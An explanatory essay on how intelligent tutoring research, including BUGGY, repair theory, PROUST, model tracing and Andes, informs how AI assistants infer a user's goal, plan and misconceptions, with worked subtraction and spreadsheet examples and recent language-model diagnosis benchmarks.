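# What intelligent tutoring research teaches AI assistants about inferring a user's real goal

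## What a tutoring system infers and what an assistant has to infer

An intelligent tutoring system is a computer program that follows and responds to a student's work on a problem step by step. Researchers began building these programs around 1970, modeling them on private human tutors, and have since built them for school algebra, college physics, programming and the repair of military electronics. The program has to infer much that the student never types, especially what the student is trying to do and what the student has misunderstood. AI assistants (general-purpose systems, usually built on language models, that answer requests and carry out tasks) now have to make much the same inferences whenever a user gives them something half-finished or broken. They have less information than a tutoring system, because nobody has told them which problem the user is working on.

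### How a tutoring session runs

VanLehn's *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* describes a tutoring session as two nested loops. The outer loop runs once per task, which is a problem that usually takes the student between a few minutes and an hour. The inner loop runs once per step, which is any action in the interface that moves the task forward, such as writing a line of algebra, drawing a vector on a diagram, or taking a voltage reading. Pressing "Save" or "Help" is not a step. Programs that collect only a final answer have no inner loop and are generally called something else, such as computer-aided instruction or web-based homework.

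Suppose the program gives a student the equation 2 + 3x = 20, and the student adds the 2 to the 3 and types 5x = 20. The program compares that line with the lines that could correctly come next, finds no match and marks it wrong. The student can try again or press a button for a hint. When the student enters 3x = 18, the program marks the line right and records a success on the skill involved. Once the student solves for x, the outer loop picks another problem.

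Tutoring systems differ in when they give feedback, how they choose the next problem, and how they treat a step they don't recognise. Some colour each entry green or red immediately. SQL-Tutor, which teaches a database query language, gives no feedback until the student submits the query. Sherlock, an Air Force trainer for electronics technicians, interrupts only when a step would seriously damage the equipment or hurt the student, and keeps its other feedback for a review afterwards. The next problem may come from a menu, a fixed list, or knowledge tracing, which is a running estimate of which skills the student has mastered. When a step matches nothing in the program, the Algebra Cognitive Tutor counts it as wrong, on the assumption that the program can recognise every correct step. SQL-Tutor counts it as right, on the assumption that students sometimes find good answers nobody anticipated.

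Hints usually come in a *hint sequence*, a series of hints on one step that runs from a general principle to the answer. The last one, the *bottom-out hint*, in effect gives the answer. In *Learning with an algebra computer tutor*, Sale and Muldner reprint a geometry tutor's sequence for finding the radius of circle A from its diameter. The first hint is an instruction to enter the radius, the second is a question about how to calculate it from the diameter, the third is the rule that a radius is half a diameter, and the fourth is the number, 46.5.

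LearnLab's *Hint sequence*, a glossary entry from a research centre on learning, explains that one button brings up the next, usually more specific hint, and another returns the student to the problem. A student who keeps pressing the first button therefore reaches 46.5 without doing any geometry. Deciding how soon to let that happen is one form of the assistance dilemma, the problem of when to give a learner information and when to withhold it.

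### The parts of the program

*Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Corbett, Koedinger and Anderson, 1997) divides the classic tutoring system into four parts: an interface, domain knowledge, a student model and teaching rules.

A tutoring system can infer much of a student's goal from where the student works in the interface. In the algebra tutor that these researchers built, a student might compare the cost of renting a car from two agencies by filling in a spreadsheet. Each cell is linked to a stored goal, so the student's choice of cell shows which part of the problem the next entry is for before the student types anything.

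Domain knowledge lets the program solve the same problems as the student, but it has to solve them in roughly the way people do if it is to follow or explain a student's reasoning. An early electronics tutor called SOPHIE I evaluated students' circuit measurements by solving sets of equations. It could recommend the best next measurement, but students had to work out the reason for it themselves.

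The student model is the program's running estimate of what the student knows, believes and is trying to do. It is typically a copy of the domain knowledge with each item marked for how well the student has learned it, sometimes with a list of known misconceptions. VanLehn thinks the term is needlessly off-putting and calls the model "nothing more than a fancy grade book". The teaching rules use this information to determine when to comment, how much to reveal and which problem comes next.

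Two lines of work matter most for inferring what a student is trying to do. One is the Cognitive Tutors, a family of programs that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University began building in 1983, first for geometry proofs and the programming language LISP and later for high-school algebra. *Cognitive Tutors* (Anderson, Corbett and colleagues, 1995) describes their common design. Each program contains if-then rules that can solve the student's problem, and it matches the student's actions to those rules, a technique called model tracing.

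Andes supported physics homework at the United States Naval Academy. In *The Andes Physics Tutoring System*, VanLehn, Lynch and colleagues present it as replacing only pencil and paper, since the textbook, lectures and assigned problems stayed the same. Students drew vectors and wrote equations much as they would on paper, so the first version of Andes had to infer from scattered entries which plan they were following.

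### Four things a "real goal" can be

When people say that an assistant missed the user's real goal, they may mean any of four things. One small example shows how they differ.

A user pastes the formula =SUM(B2:B13)/12 into a chat and writes "fix this". Column B of the user's spreadsheet holds a shop's monthly sales, and the user wants the average monthly sales. The last three cells are blank because only nine months have figures so far. If the shop sold 400 units in each of those nine months, the formula returns 300, and the user can see that 300 is wrong. The assistant sees only the formula and the words "fix this", not the spreadsheet.

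The *request* is what the user literally asks for. Here, the user asks the assistant to fix the formula but doesn't say what a correct result would be.

The *task goal* is the outcome the user is trying to reach, here the average over the months so far, which is 400. The formula =AVERAGE(B2:B13) gives this result because AVERAGE skips blank cells. But another user could paste the same SUM formula with a different task goal. If the shop closed for good in September and the owner wants its sales averaged over the whole year, 12 is the right divisor. The error is then somewhere else, perhaps in a sales figure stored as text, which SUM ignores.

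The *plan* is the sequence of steps the user is taking toward the goal, which here means adding up the months and dividing by a count typed in by hand. An assistant can keep that plan and change 12 to 9, which gives the right answer until the October figure arrives, or it can drop the plan and use AVERAGE. The choice matters more if the user means to copy the formula to a dozen other shops with different numbers of blank months, which the pasted text doesn't rule out.

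The *purpose* is why the user is doing the task, above all whether they want to learn from it or get it done. A manager with a meeting in ten minutes wants a working formula, while a student on a bookkeeping course may need to see that the blank months add nothing to the sum yet still count in the divisor. Giving only =AVERAGE(B2:B13) is enough for the manager, but it gives the student the bottom-out hint first.

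In a tutoring system, the school has settled most of this before the student starts. The exercise sets the task goal and the course sets the purpose, though some students only want to finish. The request is often just a press of the hint button. The program still has to infer the student's plan and what the student knows. The assistant asked about the spreadsheet formula has only the request and must infer everything else.

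### What a tutoring system has and an assistant lacks

The largest difference is that a tutoring system already has the problem the student is working on. An author enters each Andes exercise in a formal version alongside the text that students read, and the authoring tool solves it before any student sees it. When a student's equation looks odd, the program can compare it with that solution. An assistant looking at =SUM(B2:B13)/12 has no exercise to compare it with. The formula correctly averages twelve numbers, so it doesn't show on its own whether the user has made a mistake.

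The acceptable solutions to a set problem are also bounded, though there can be many. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor solves each problem in advance in every way its designers accept, then looks for the student's step among the results. Corbett and colleagues describe problems with thousands of solution paths. In Andes, a problem with N basic equations allows on the order of 2^N combinations of them, too many to list, so its builders needed an algebraic method for checking what students wrote. Still, all of those equations belong to a single known situation. For a request like "fix this", nobody can list the acceptable outcomes, because they depend on a task goal that the user has not stated.

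A misreading can therefore do more harm in an assistant than in a tutor. Corbett and colleagues point out that a program in open dialogue is stuck when it does not understand a question, whereas a program with a set problem can always give advice, even if it cannot interpret what the student just did. It can suggest a sound next step towards the known answer. An assistant has no known answer to fall back on. If it treats the blank months as months of zero sales, the user can get the wrong number even if the rest of its advice is flawless.

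The school also sets the purpose, which determines what counts as wrong. VanLehn defines an incorrect step as one that the system should comment on to meet its current teaching objectives, so correctness depends on what the instructors want. In Sherlock's case, instructors at two Air Force bases disagreed about which repair steps were correct because the bases weighed the technician's time and the cost of replacement parts differently. Sherlock's messages therefore describe the trade-off, for instance that an action saves time but raises the cost, instead of calling the action wrong. Sherlock's designers could consult the instructors beforehand, but an assistant has to learn the user's standard from the user.

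A tutoring system also observes the same student many times. At ten homework problems a week, a student attempts about 130 in a semester. Many of them exercise the same skills, and each attempt adds to the student model. An assistant may have only one conversation with a user. Some assistants keep notes from earlier conversations, which helps, but those conversations may cover unrelated tasks, such as a formula, a cover letter and a train timetable, and so provide no repeated evidence about any one skill.

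Within a single task, systems also differ in how much of the student's work they can observe. VanLehn (1987), in *Student Modelling*, calls this bandwidth and distinguishes three levels. At the lowest, the program receives only the final answer. At the middle level, it also receives intermediate states, such as each line of an algebraic solution. The highest level approximates the student's train of thought, and the LISP tutor came near it by having students choose their next goal from menus. VanLehn considers bandwidth perhaps the most important property of a student-modelling problem because it has the most influence on which diagnostic methods can work.

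A pasted formula is at the bottom of that scale. The assistant does not see the two versions the user tried before, or the figures in column B. An assistant built into the spreadsheet program could read the cells and find the three blanks straight away, but it would still have to guess whether the blanks mean "no sales" or "not yet".

### What an assistant has that older tutoring systems lacked

Assistants do have an advantage over older tutoring systems, because they can handle open conversation. The first intelligent tutoring program, SCHOLAR, tried in 1970 to hold a conversation about South American geography, with both sides asking and answering questions. Language proved so hard to process that most later builders turned to set problems, where students enter equations or code that a program can parse much more easily. AutoTutor kept the conversation, but it measured how closely a student's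 sentence resembled sentences that an author had written for that question. An assistant today can ask whether the blank months should count and use an answer such as "no, we haven't got there yet". Users can also volunteer their purpose, which few of the older interfaces let them do.

Assistants also cover more subjects. Each of the older systems covered only one, and people had to write its knowledge by hand. Aleven (2010), in *Rule-Based Cognitive Modeling for Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, cites an estimate of 200 to 300 hours of highly skilled labour for one hour of instruction. By 2005 Andes had 550 physics rules covering 356 problems, and LearnLab later reported 915 rules and 556 problems. Those rules couldn't help a student with a chemistry question, whereas an assistant can go from a spreadsheet to a chemistry problem to a contract without anyone writing new rules.

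One advantage of the hand-written rules was that designers could trace a Cognitive Tutor's interpretation of a student's step to a particular rule, which they could read and correct. An assistant's interpretation of a user's mistake can't be traced to such a rule. The assistant's broader knowledge also doesn't tell it what the user is trying to do. If it knows twenty ways to get an average wrong, it has twenty possible explanations for =SUM(B2:B13)/12, and the formula alone gives it little basis for choosing among them.

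## Explaining errors: systematic mistakes and slips

Several errors by the same person often have a single explanation, even when each error alone could have many. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy whose teacher believed for much of a school year that his arithmetic mistakes were random. In one word problem, a family had driven 2,975 miles and had 1,828 still to go, and the boy had to find the total distance. He answered 3,191 instead of 4,803. He had done the sum on scrap paper, so the teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems as well as addition.

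One pupil read the problem correctly and chose the right calculation, so his goal and plan were both sound. All his errors came from one small part of the procedure. Whenever a column came to ten or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and dropped the other one. In the units column, 5 + 8 is 13, so he wrote 1. The tens gave 9, which he wrote correctly. The hundreds gave 17, so he wrote 1 again, and the thousands gave 3. He did the same in multiplication, working out 8 × 6 = 48 and writing 4. Brown and colleagues thought he was erratic until they found the rule. They came to see pupils as "remarkably able procedure followers" who often follow the wrong procedure.

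A *bug* is a faulty procedure that a person follows consistently, so it predicts their wrong answers. A *slip* is an unsystematic error by someone who knows how to do the step. Pointing out the wrong line is enough for someone who slipped, but someone with a bug will correct that line and make the same mistake on the next problem.

Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, say that a pupil has a bug only if the bug reproduces the pupil's answers to the entire test, including the exact digits of the wrong ones. Random errors would almost never match a bug this closely.

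### How BUGGY looks for a bug

Brown and Burton built this idea into BUGGY, a program they described in 1978. A later version was called DEBUGGY. BUGGY represents a skill as a network of sub-procedures. For subtraction, one sub-procedure handles a column and calls on others to compare the two digits, borrow ten, reduce the next digit to the left and write down the difference. Langley, Wogulis and Ohlsson (1989), in *Rules and Principles in Cognitive Diagnosis*, explain that some sub-procedures have faulty versions stored beside the correct one. If a faulty version replaces the correct one, the whole procedure still runs to the end but gives wrong answers on some problems.

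To diagnose a pupil's errors, the program works through the pupil's test with each faulty variant in turn and keeps the variants whose answers match the pupil's. *Error Patterns* (Orey, 1987), a master's thesis on these programs, reports that DEBUGGY classed a pupil as consistent, fairly consistent or inconsistent according to how many of the pupil's answers a variant matched. Its catalogue held 110 single bugs and 20 compounds of two or more. The researchers had compiled it from the answers of 1,325 pupils to a 15-item test.

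### Why one wrong answer is rarely enough

Suppose a pupil works out 42 − 17 and writes 35 instead of 25. At least two bugs lead to 35, and the pupil's answer to 42 − 19 would distinguish them.

| What the pupil does | 42 − 17 | 42 − 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracts correctly | 25 | 23 |
| Always takes the smaller digit from the larger | 35 | 37 |
| Borrows ten but does not reduce the next column | 35 | 33 |

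On the first problem, one pupil takes 2 from 7 and the other takes 7 from 12, so both write 5. When the lower digit is bigger than the upper one by *d*, the first pupil writes *d* and the second writes 10 − *d*, which are equal only when *d* is 5. A teacher who didn't notice this could set a whole page of problems where *d* is 5 and never find out which bug a pupil had.

The second problem also helps with slips. A pupil who knows how to borrow but forgot to reduce the 4 on this one occasion will probably answer 23 the next time. Two problems can't rule out two slips in a row, which is one reason for giving fifteen. (Later student models put a number on the chance of a slip.)

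Without a second problem, the best guess is the more common bug. Langley and colleagues reprint counts of the most frequent subtraction bugs: taking the smaller digit from the larger appears 124 times, and borrowing without reducing the next column appears 22 times. If those were the only two candidates and the counts held for this pupil's class, guessing the first would be right about 85% of the time. Roughly one child in seven would still get a lesson on the wrong bug, and a second problem such as 42 − 19 takes only a few seconds.

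Correct answers also help diagnose an error. *Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do teachers' work, includes a pupil's answers to eight subtraction problems. The pupil correctly answers only the two that need no borrowing, as the smaller-from-larger rule predicts. Careless slips would not follow this pattern so closely. Trouble with zeros doesn't explain it either, because three of the wrong answers are to problems with no zero in them. To pass, the agent has to state the rule itself. "A borrowing problem" is too vague a diagnosis to predict what the pupil will write next.

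The same reasoning applies to the user who pasted =SUM(B2:B13)/12. If the user adds that the formula returns 300 when the shop sells 400 units every month, the result is three quarters of what it should be. That would fit a sheet with only nine of the twelve months filled in, whereas one month's figure stored as text would have given about 367. The extra number helps the assistant narrow down the cause, as 42 − 19 does with the pupil's error. As with the pupil, another cause could also fit, such as three figures stored as text.

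### Repairs: what people do when they get stuck

BUGGY's catalogue lists pupils' bugs, but it doesn't explain why pupils have those bugs and not others. Brown and VanLehn call the catalogue "ad hoc (by design!)" because they had described each bug in the most flexible language they could find. Repair theory was their attempt to derive the bugs from a few principles.

In repair theory, a systematic mistake starts with an incomplete procedure. The pupil never learned part of the skill, or has forgotten it, and follows the rest as faithfully as possible. The missing part makes no difference on many problems, but on others the pupil reaches an *impasse*, where the next step requires an action the pupil believes is impossible, such as taking one away from zero. An ordinary computer program would stop there, but the pupil improvises a *repair* and carries on.

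Brown and VanLehn model the improvising with rules of thumb that propose repairs and *critics* that reject those leading to something unreasonable. A repair that left a hole in the middle of the answer, for instance, might look wrong even to a child who can't borrow. Every repair that survives should correspond to a bug that some pupil has. The theory also has to avoid generating "star-bugs", procedures so absurd that expert diagnosticians agree no child would ever follow them.

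Two bugs from Langley and colleagues' list show how this could work. In 904 − 237, which equals 667, the units column needs a ten, but the tens digit is 0. Pupils who never learned to borrow from a zero get stuck there. One pupil skips the step he can't do and adds ten to the units without changing the 0. He then borrows normally in the tens column and gets 677. Another takes one from the 9 for the units column, then takes one from it again for the tens column, and gets 577. Both pupils lack the same knowledge and get stuck at the same point, but their answers differ by 100.

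Brown and VanLehn acknowledge that their theory has gaps and call it work in progress. They are more satisfied with the account of repairs than with the part that generates incomplete procedures. Deleting pieces of the full method is their formal way to describe which incomplete procedures can occur. They don't claim that a pupil really knew the full method and then lost a piece of it.

Still, the theory is useful for interpreting odd behaviour, because it suggests that a strange step can show where someone got stuck rather than what they want. The pupil who got 577 wanted to finish the subtraction, and he borrowed two hundreds from the 9 when he reached a step he didn't know how to do.

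This could happen with the spreadsheet. Suppose the user first wrote =AVERAGE(B2:B13) for every shop. One shop hadn't opened yet, so its column was empty and AVERAGE returned a division error. The user replaced the formula with =SUM(B2:B13)/12, which returns 0 for an empty column, and copied that to all the other shops. The 12 is a patch to avoid the error, so an assistant that takes it as proof that the user wants a twelve-month average will preserve the one part of the formula the user never cared about. What the user was trying to do just before the odd step is better evidence of the task goal. Brown and VanLehn argue that their theory extends beyond subtraction, but their data come from subtraction tests, so applying it to spreadsheets is only a reasonable hypothesis.

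### The half that nobody could diagnose

*The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) reports that programs of this kind could not diagnose about half of the children. (This is John Burton, not the Richard Burton who worked on BUGGY.) The figure covers BUGGY and two later approaches to subtraction, so a better search method alone had not solved the problem.

Some pupils use one faulty procedure, or bug, at the start of a test and another at the end, which VanLehn named *bug migration*. Repair theory's explanation is that the gap in the pupil's knowledge stays the same, but the pupil can repair it in different ways on different occasions. The reference page *Repair Theory (K. VanLehn)* quotes this explanation from a book VanLehn published in 1990. A program that looks for a single bug would classify a child who gets 677-type answers on Monday and 577-type answers on Tuesday as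 inconsistent, but a teacher would make the same diagnosis on both days, that the child can't borrow from zero.

Pupils may also learn during the test. Orey points out that DEBUGGY would then class a child who had just worked out the right method as inconsistent. Such learning seems to be uncommon. Orey cites a study by Young and O'Shea in which only two of 51 test papers showed a child making an error consistently and then getting it right from some point on. That count doesn't cover children who switched from one bug to another, so we can learn little from it about migration.

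These programs also received only final answers, the lowest of VanLehn's three levels of bandwidth. Young and O'Shea found it crucial to have the children's own worksheets, with the crossings-out and the small 1s written when borrowing, but no program of the time could read those. PROUST, which diagnosed errors in students' Pascal programs, had more to work with because a Pascal program sets out the student's solution step by step.

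Some of the unexplained errors may not come from any stable procedure. In *Automatic Diagnosis of Students' Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics*, Feldman, Cho and colleagues (2018) collected answers from about 300 pupils and found clear systematic mistakes in only 13% of the answers. Their program reproduced 86% of those, but an assistant that assumed a hidden rule behind every wrong answer would often be inventing one.

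Orey's thesis raises the question of whether a correct bug diagnosis tells a teacher much. Orey gave a subtraction test to five eight-year-olds, who were picked for their error patterns, and then interviewed each of them about what they understood. The error patterns had no clear connection to the interviews. Orey concluded that a good system should use both, while the 1992 article leans towards the interview. Five children are too few to settle the matter, but a rule that reproduces a child's answers describes what the child writes, and two children who write the same answers may understand different amounts about why borrowing works.

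The last limit of bug libraries is the work needed to build them. Langley and colleagues name this as the main disadvantage, because somebody has to study a lot of real pupils' work in each subject to find out which bugs occur. Subtraction alone took thousands of tests and produced more than a hundred bugs. Feldman and colleagues avoided the list by having their program work out how a pupil might have combined basic skills into a wrong procedure. Of the procedures it inferred, 53% matched a known misconception exactly and 77% matched one at least in part. This approach works for arithmetic, where the basic skills are few and a program can execute them.

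### How well language models diagnose misconceptions

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people get things wrong. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that they have partial knowledge of these errors, but are much better at solving a problem than at working out how someone else failed to solve it.

Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, used 1,857 school mathematics questions from Eedi, an online learning platform. Each question has four options, and teachers had labelled many of the wrong options with the misconceptions that would lead pupils to choose them. In one test, a model received a description of a misconception and had to pick the option that a pupil with that misconception would choose. GPT-4.1 solved 92.4% of the questions but picked the expected wrong answer only 66.3% of the time. The figures for GPT-4o were 85.0% and 64.1%.

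In the other test, the model worked in the opposite direction, from a wrong answer to its cause. It wrote a description of the likely misconception, and software ranked the dataset's 2,587 labels by how closely they resembled that description. The model scored 1 if the correct label came first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third, and so on, with 0 if the label fell below 25th place. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.271.

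That score is low, but the test is also harsh. The model saw only one wrong answer per question, and the 42 − 17 example shows that one wrong answer may have two good explanations. The labels also record what teachers thought each wrong option would reveal, which no pupil confirmed. In some of the cases the model failed, therefore, no diagnostician could have known the right explanation.

*MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) comes closer to BUGGY's standard because it tests whether a model can predict a pupil's next wrong answer. It turns 101 documented bugs into small programs that can generate a pupil's faulty work on new problems. In one example, a pupil wrongly simplifies √(x² + 25) to x + 5 and gets 13 at x = 8. The model must then predict the same pupil's answer for the straight-line distance after walking 8 blocks east and 3 blocks north, which would be 11 with the same bug.

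Nine openly available models solved 65.7% of the problems correctly on average. They predicted the pupil's wrong answer 56.1% of the time when the second problem had the same form as the first, and 40.5% of the time when it had a different form, as in the walking example. Seeing the pupil's written steps raised the 40.5% to 46.5%, which fits VanLehn's point about bandwidth. Describing the bug in words helped less than showing it, and models that received only a description predicted the pupil's answer 32.3% of the time.

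Results varied widely between models. Llama-3.3-70B solved 70.4% of the problems and predicted 34.6% of the reworded errors, while gpt-oss-120b solved slightly fewer problems (65.0%) but predicted far more of the errors (56.9%). A model's skill at mathematics therefore doesn't determine how well it predicts someone else's mistakes. None of the nine models was among the strongest of its day, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the percentages are better evidence of what is difficult for models than of what a current assistant can do.

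Both of these studies used errors that researchers or teachers had written down in advance. *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) used 922 real conversations between pupils and human tutors. The tutors had labelled each pupil's misconception, using 546 different labels in all, and were at least 75% sure of each diagnosis. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a conversation and the full list and asked for the ten most likely labels, it ranked the correct label first less often than a program that counted shared keywords. They got better results with a method in which one model writes a guess in its own words, a search finds the labels closest to that guess, and a model ranks those labels. The best version used Qwen 2.5 7B, a fairly small model that they had trained on the tutors' labels.

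One of their examples shows how slippery the labels are. A pupil chose 14 as the value of 7². The tutor's label was that the pupil confuses squaring with doubling, and the system's answer was that the pupil multiplies the base by the exponent. For 7² these come to the same thing. Asking for 7³ would help to separate them, since a pupil who multiplies the base by the exponent will answer 21 and a pupil who merely thinks "squared" means "doubled" has no reason to. It is the subtraction example again, with a model in place of BUGGY, and a bigger model would not have fixed it. (How strictly one marks the answers matters as well, as *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) found when scoring AI tutors.)

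Models also have trouble keeping up a mistake they are supposed to make. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied models that played pupils so that teachers could practise on them. One such pupil was supposed to take the smaller digit from the larger. In the subtraction conversations, about two thirds of the departures from the script involved the "pupil" using knowledge or methods it should not have had. When the researchers replayed moments where this had happened, GPT-5.3-chat broke character again in 61.7% of the subtraction cases when it saw only the teacher's question, and in 70% to 90% when it also had the earlier conversation in some form. The researchers chose these moments because a model had already failed at them, so the figures don't show how often such failures happen in general.

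More capable models mostly did better on this test, but extra reasoning didn't reliably help. In the versions with a conversation, GPT-5.5 broke character more often at its high reasoning setting than with reasoning switched off. Although diagnosis is a different task from acting, an assistant checking a diagnosis also has to work through the user's faulty rule without quietly correcting it. These results suggest that it shouldn't rely on its reasoning alone to do that.

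### Whether assistants still need a catalogue

Language models remove one part of the catalogue problem. BUGGY could find bugs alone or in combination, but only if someone had entered them. A language model can propose an explanation for an error that isn't on any list, in any subject, but that explanation still needs to be checked.

Ross and Andreas found a way to do part of this without a catalogue. Their training method has a model generate a wrong answer to a question, propose a misconception that would explain it, and then answer the question as a pupil with that misconception would. If that produces the original wrong answer, the example gets extra weight in training. Like BUGGY, the method favors diagnoses that reproduce the error. The gains were small. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters improved from 40.8% to 44.4% at picking the expected wrong answer, and its score for naming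 the misconception rose from 0.178 to 0.204.

A catalogue of errors still helps where people have written one. Jin, Dass and Goel (2026), in *From Explanation to Diagnosis*, added one to Ivy, an AI coach for an online graduate course at Georgia Tech. For 22 wrong answers to nine quiz questions, instructors recorded the mistaken belief behind each answer and what to say about it. Expert raters then scored Ivy's feedback with and without these records on a scale from 0 to 2. Accuracy hardly changed, rising from 1.42 to 1.58 with the records. But the score for addressing the student's misconception rose from 0.95 to 1.50, and the score for giving the student something to do next rose from 0.47 to 1.32. Without the records, Ivy tended to explain the correct method again. The trial was tiny and didn't measure whether any student learned more. It also assigned each wrong answer a single cause,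 though an answer such as 42 − 17 = 35 can have more than one.

A general assistant can't count on having such a record for the user's mistake, but it can use BUGGY's method on a small scale. It can state the suspected rule precisely enough to run, apply it to everything the user has shown, including the correct parts, and drop the explanation if the results don't match. With a spreadsheet or code, it can often run the faulty version itself, which avoids the risk of accidentally correcting the mistake while tracing it. If two explanations fit everything the user has shown, the assistant needs another example that distinguishes them.

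## Inferring the plan behind incomplete or incorrect work

In a subtraction test, the pupil's goal is known and only the procedure is in doubt. A page of code or a half-finished physics problem is harder to interpret because each line serves part of a larger plan, and a tutor can't tell whether a line is wrong without knowing which part it serves. Tutoring researchers have tried several ways to infer this, which differ mostly in how much freedom they leave the student.

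### PROUST: reading code by its goals

*PROUST* (Johnson and Soloway, 1983) describes a beginner who had to write a program to average a series of numbers, stopping at 99999. The program read the first number into a variable called New, but then had New := New + 1 where it should have read the next number. If the first number is 10, the program averages 10, 11, 12 and so on up to 99998, which nobody would want. One line earlier, the student had correctly written Count := Count + 1 to get the next count, and seems to have concluded from this that adding one to any variable gets its next value.

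New := New + 1 is valid Pascal, but it is a bug if the programmer meant it to fetch the next input. Johnson and Soloway therefore treat a bug as a mismatch between a program and what its author intended, and they count slips as bugs too. Running the program often gives too little information to find the mismatch, since many different bugs can cause an endless loop. *Intention-Based Diagnosis of Programming Errors* (Johnson and Soloway, 1984) argues that reasoning back from faulty behaviour fails with beginners because their programs vary so much. Their group's earlier program, MENO, searched for known error patterns without considering what each piece of code was for, and by their own account it "failed miserably".

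PROUST starts from a description of the task. Its test case was the Rainfall Problem, in which Noah types in each day's rainfall until he enters 99999. The student's program has to reject negative amounts and print the number of valid days, the number of rainy days, the average and the maximum. PROUST treats each requirement as a goal. For each goal it stores one or more plans, meaning stock ways of achieving the goal in code, including clumsy ones that no expert would use. It then proceeds roughly like this:

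1. Take a goal from the list, such as counting the valid days.
2. Look up a plan for it. A counter needs a line that sets a variable to 0 before the loop and a line that adds 1 inside the loop.
3. Guess which of the student's variables is the counter, and look for the two lines where the plan puts them.
4. If the code doesn't quite fit, try to explain the difference. Some rules cover harmless variations, such as repeating a line in both branches of an IF statement, and others cover known faults.
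5. If the explanation assumes a fault, look for another reading of the program with fewer or milder faults.

The goals also provide checks on one another. If Valid counts the valid days, the program should divide the total rainfall by Valid to get the average, so finding that division makes that interpretation of Valid more credible.

The search for a milder reading decides what PROUST tells a student who wrote this:

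```
IF Rain = 0 THEN
  Valid := Valid + 1
ELSE
  Rainy := Rainy + 1;
...
Avg := Sum / Valid
```

Suppose the rainfall on four days is 0, 0, 3 and 5 inches. The average is 2, but the program divides 8 by the two dry days and prints 4. The student may have meant Valid to count every day, with the counting line in each branch, but left it out of one. Or the student may have meant to count dry and rainy days separately and add the counts, but forgot the addition and used Valid for both the dry days and the total. PROUST ranks a variable with two meanings as an extremely severe fault and a missing copy of a line as a slip, so it reports the missing line. That may well be the better guess, but a student who really is confused about variables will be told only about an oversight.

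Johnson and Soloway tested PROUST on 206 students' programs, taking the first version from each student that had no syntax errors. It gave a full report on 137 of them (67%). Those programs contained 444 faults, of which PROUST found 419 (94%). It also raised 32 false alarms, so about one in 14 of the faults it reported was not real. It gave no report on the other 69 programs, because its designers thought no advice was better than bad advice and had it check how well its interpretation fitted each program. The 94% therefore covers only the programs that passed those checks. Johnson and Soloway expected that PROUST would always fail on some programs: those with very rare faults, those built on plans nobody had entered, and those so ambiguous that only a conversation with the student could clarify them. They recommended a human teacher for these.

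Braun, Bennett and colleagues (1989), in *Developing and Evaluating a Machine-Scorable, Constrained Constructed-Response Item*, cite a later test in which PROUST fully analysed 79% of programs, partly analysed 17% and failed on 4%. In their own study, they gave students a faulty program to correct instead of a blank page, and PROUST could then analyse 94% of the Rainfall programs. MicroPROUST, a version a tenth of the size, had analysed 42% of the programs that students wrote from scratch for another problem. It analysed 83% when students corrected a faulty program instead. A person examined 105 of the programs it could not analyse and traced every failure to something missing from its stored knowledge. Adding one rule resolved 30 of these failures.

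It is much easier to notice that a program is wrong than to say what its author did wrong. MicroPROUST's judgments of whether a program was correct matched a human reader's 94% of the time, but its judgments of individual faults matched 384 times and differed 322 times. Human readers also often disagree about individual faults, so MicroPROUST wasn't necessarily wrong in all 322 cases.

### Model tracing: checking each step as it comes

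PROUST has to interpret a whole program because the student wrote it without interruption. Model tracing, the method of the Cognitive Tutors, interprets each step as the student enters it. Given 2 + 3x = 20, the tutor applies every relevant rule, correct or faulty, to get a short list of possible next lines. One faulty rule adds unlike terms and produces 5x = 20. If the student types that line, the tutor can infer from the matching rule what the student probably did and show a message written for that mistake.

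Immediate feedback reduces the number of possibilities a tutor must consider. Suppose three correct and three faulty rules apply at every step. A tutor that checks only after four steps has 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 possible sequences to consider. If it instead checks every step and has the student fix any error before continuing, it compares six candidates four times, or 24 in all. It also never has to work out what follows from an uncorrected error.

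Conati and VanLehn, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Cognitive Apprenticeship*, call model tracing a very simple form of plan recognition. They point out that model-tracing tutors keep the task manageable by limiting which solutions they accept and by asking the student when more than one interpretation remains.

This gives the student less freedom. Someone might solve 2 + 3x = 20 by trying x = 6 and checking that 2 + 18 is 20, which is a sound method. If nobody has written a rule for trial and checking, a tutor that treats unmatched steps as errors will mark it wrong. Students also can't follow a bad idea for a few lines and discover for themselves where it fails. And the tutor loses some evidence, because it stops the student before a faulty procedure can show up in several lines of the same solution.

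An assistant usually sees the work after the user has finished or got stuck, so its position is closer to PROUST's. An assistant built into a code editor could watch every change, but it can't make a professional programmer repair one line before typing the next. People often leave code broken for twenty minutes while they rearrange it.

### Andes: weighing several plans at once

Conati and VanLehn wanted to let physics students enter correct steps in any order and still work out which plan each student was following. In one of their problems, a boy with a mass of 75 kg holds a 40-newton bag of flour, and the student has to find how hard the floor pushes up on the boy's feet. The student can find the boy's weight, 75 × 9.8 = 735 newtons, and add 40. Or the student can convert the flour's weight to a mass, 40 ÷ 9.8 ≈ 4.1 kg, add the boy's mass to get 79.1 kg, and convert that total to a weight.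 Both plans give 775 newtons, so the answer alone doesn't show which one the student used.

Their program first generates all the correct solutions from its physics rules, and adds incorrect plans if someone has entered the faulty rules behind them. When the student types an equation, the program finds every way of deriving it and adds these derivations to a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities. The network links each derivation to the physics rules the student would need to know and to the plan it belongs to. It always includes the possibility that the student guessed or copied the equation, and allows a small chance that a student produced a step without knowing the rule or having the plan in mind.

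Suppose the student types two equations, one setting the floor's push equal to the total weight and one calculating the flour's mass. The first fits both plans, but the second is useful only in the plan that adds masses, so the probability of that plan rises. The evidence also raises the probability that the student knows how weight and mass are related. If the student asks for help, the program can suggest adding the boy's mass to the flour's. A hint about the boy's weight would be just as correct but would belong to the plan the student isn't following.

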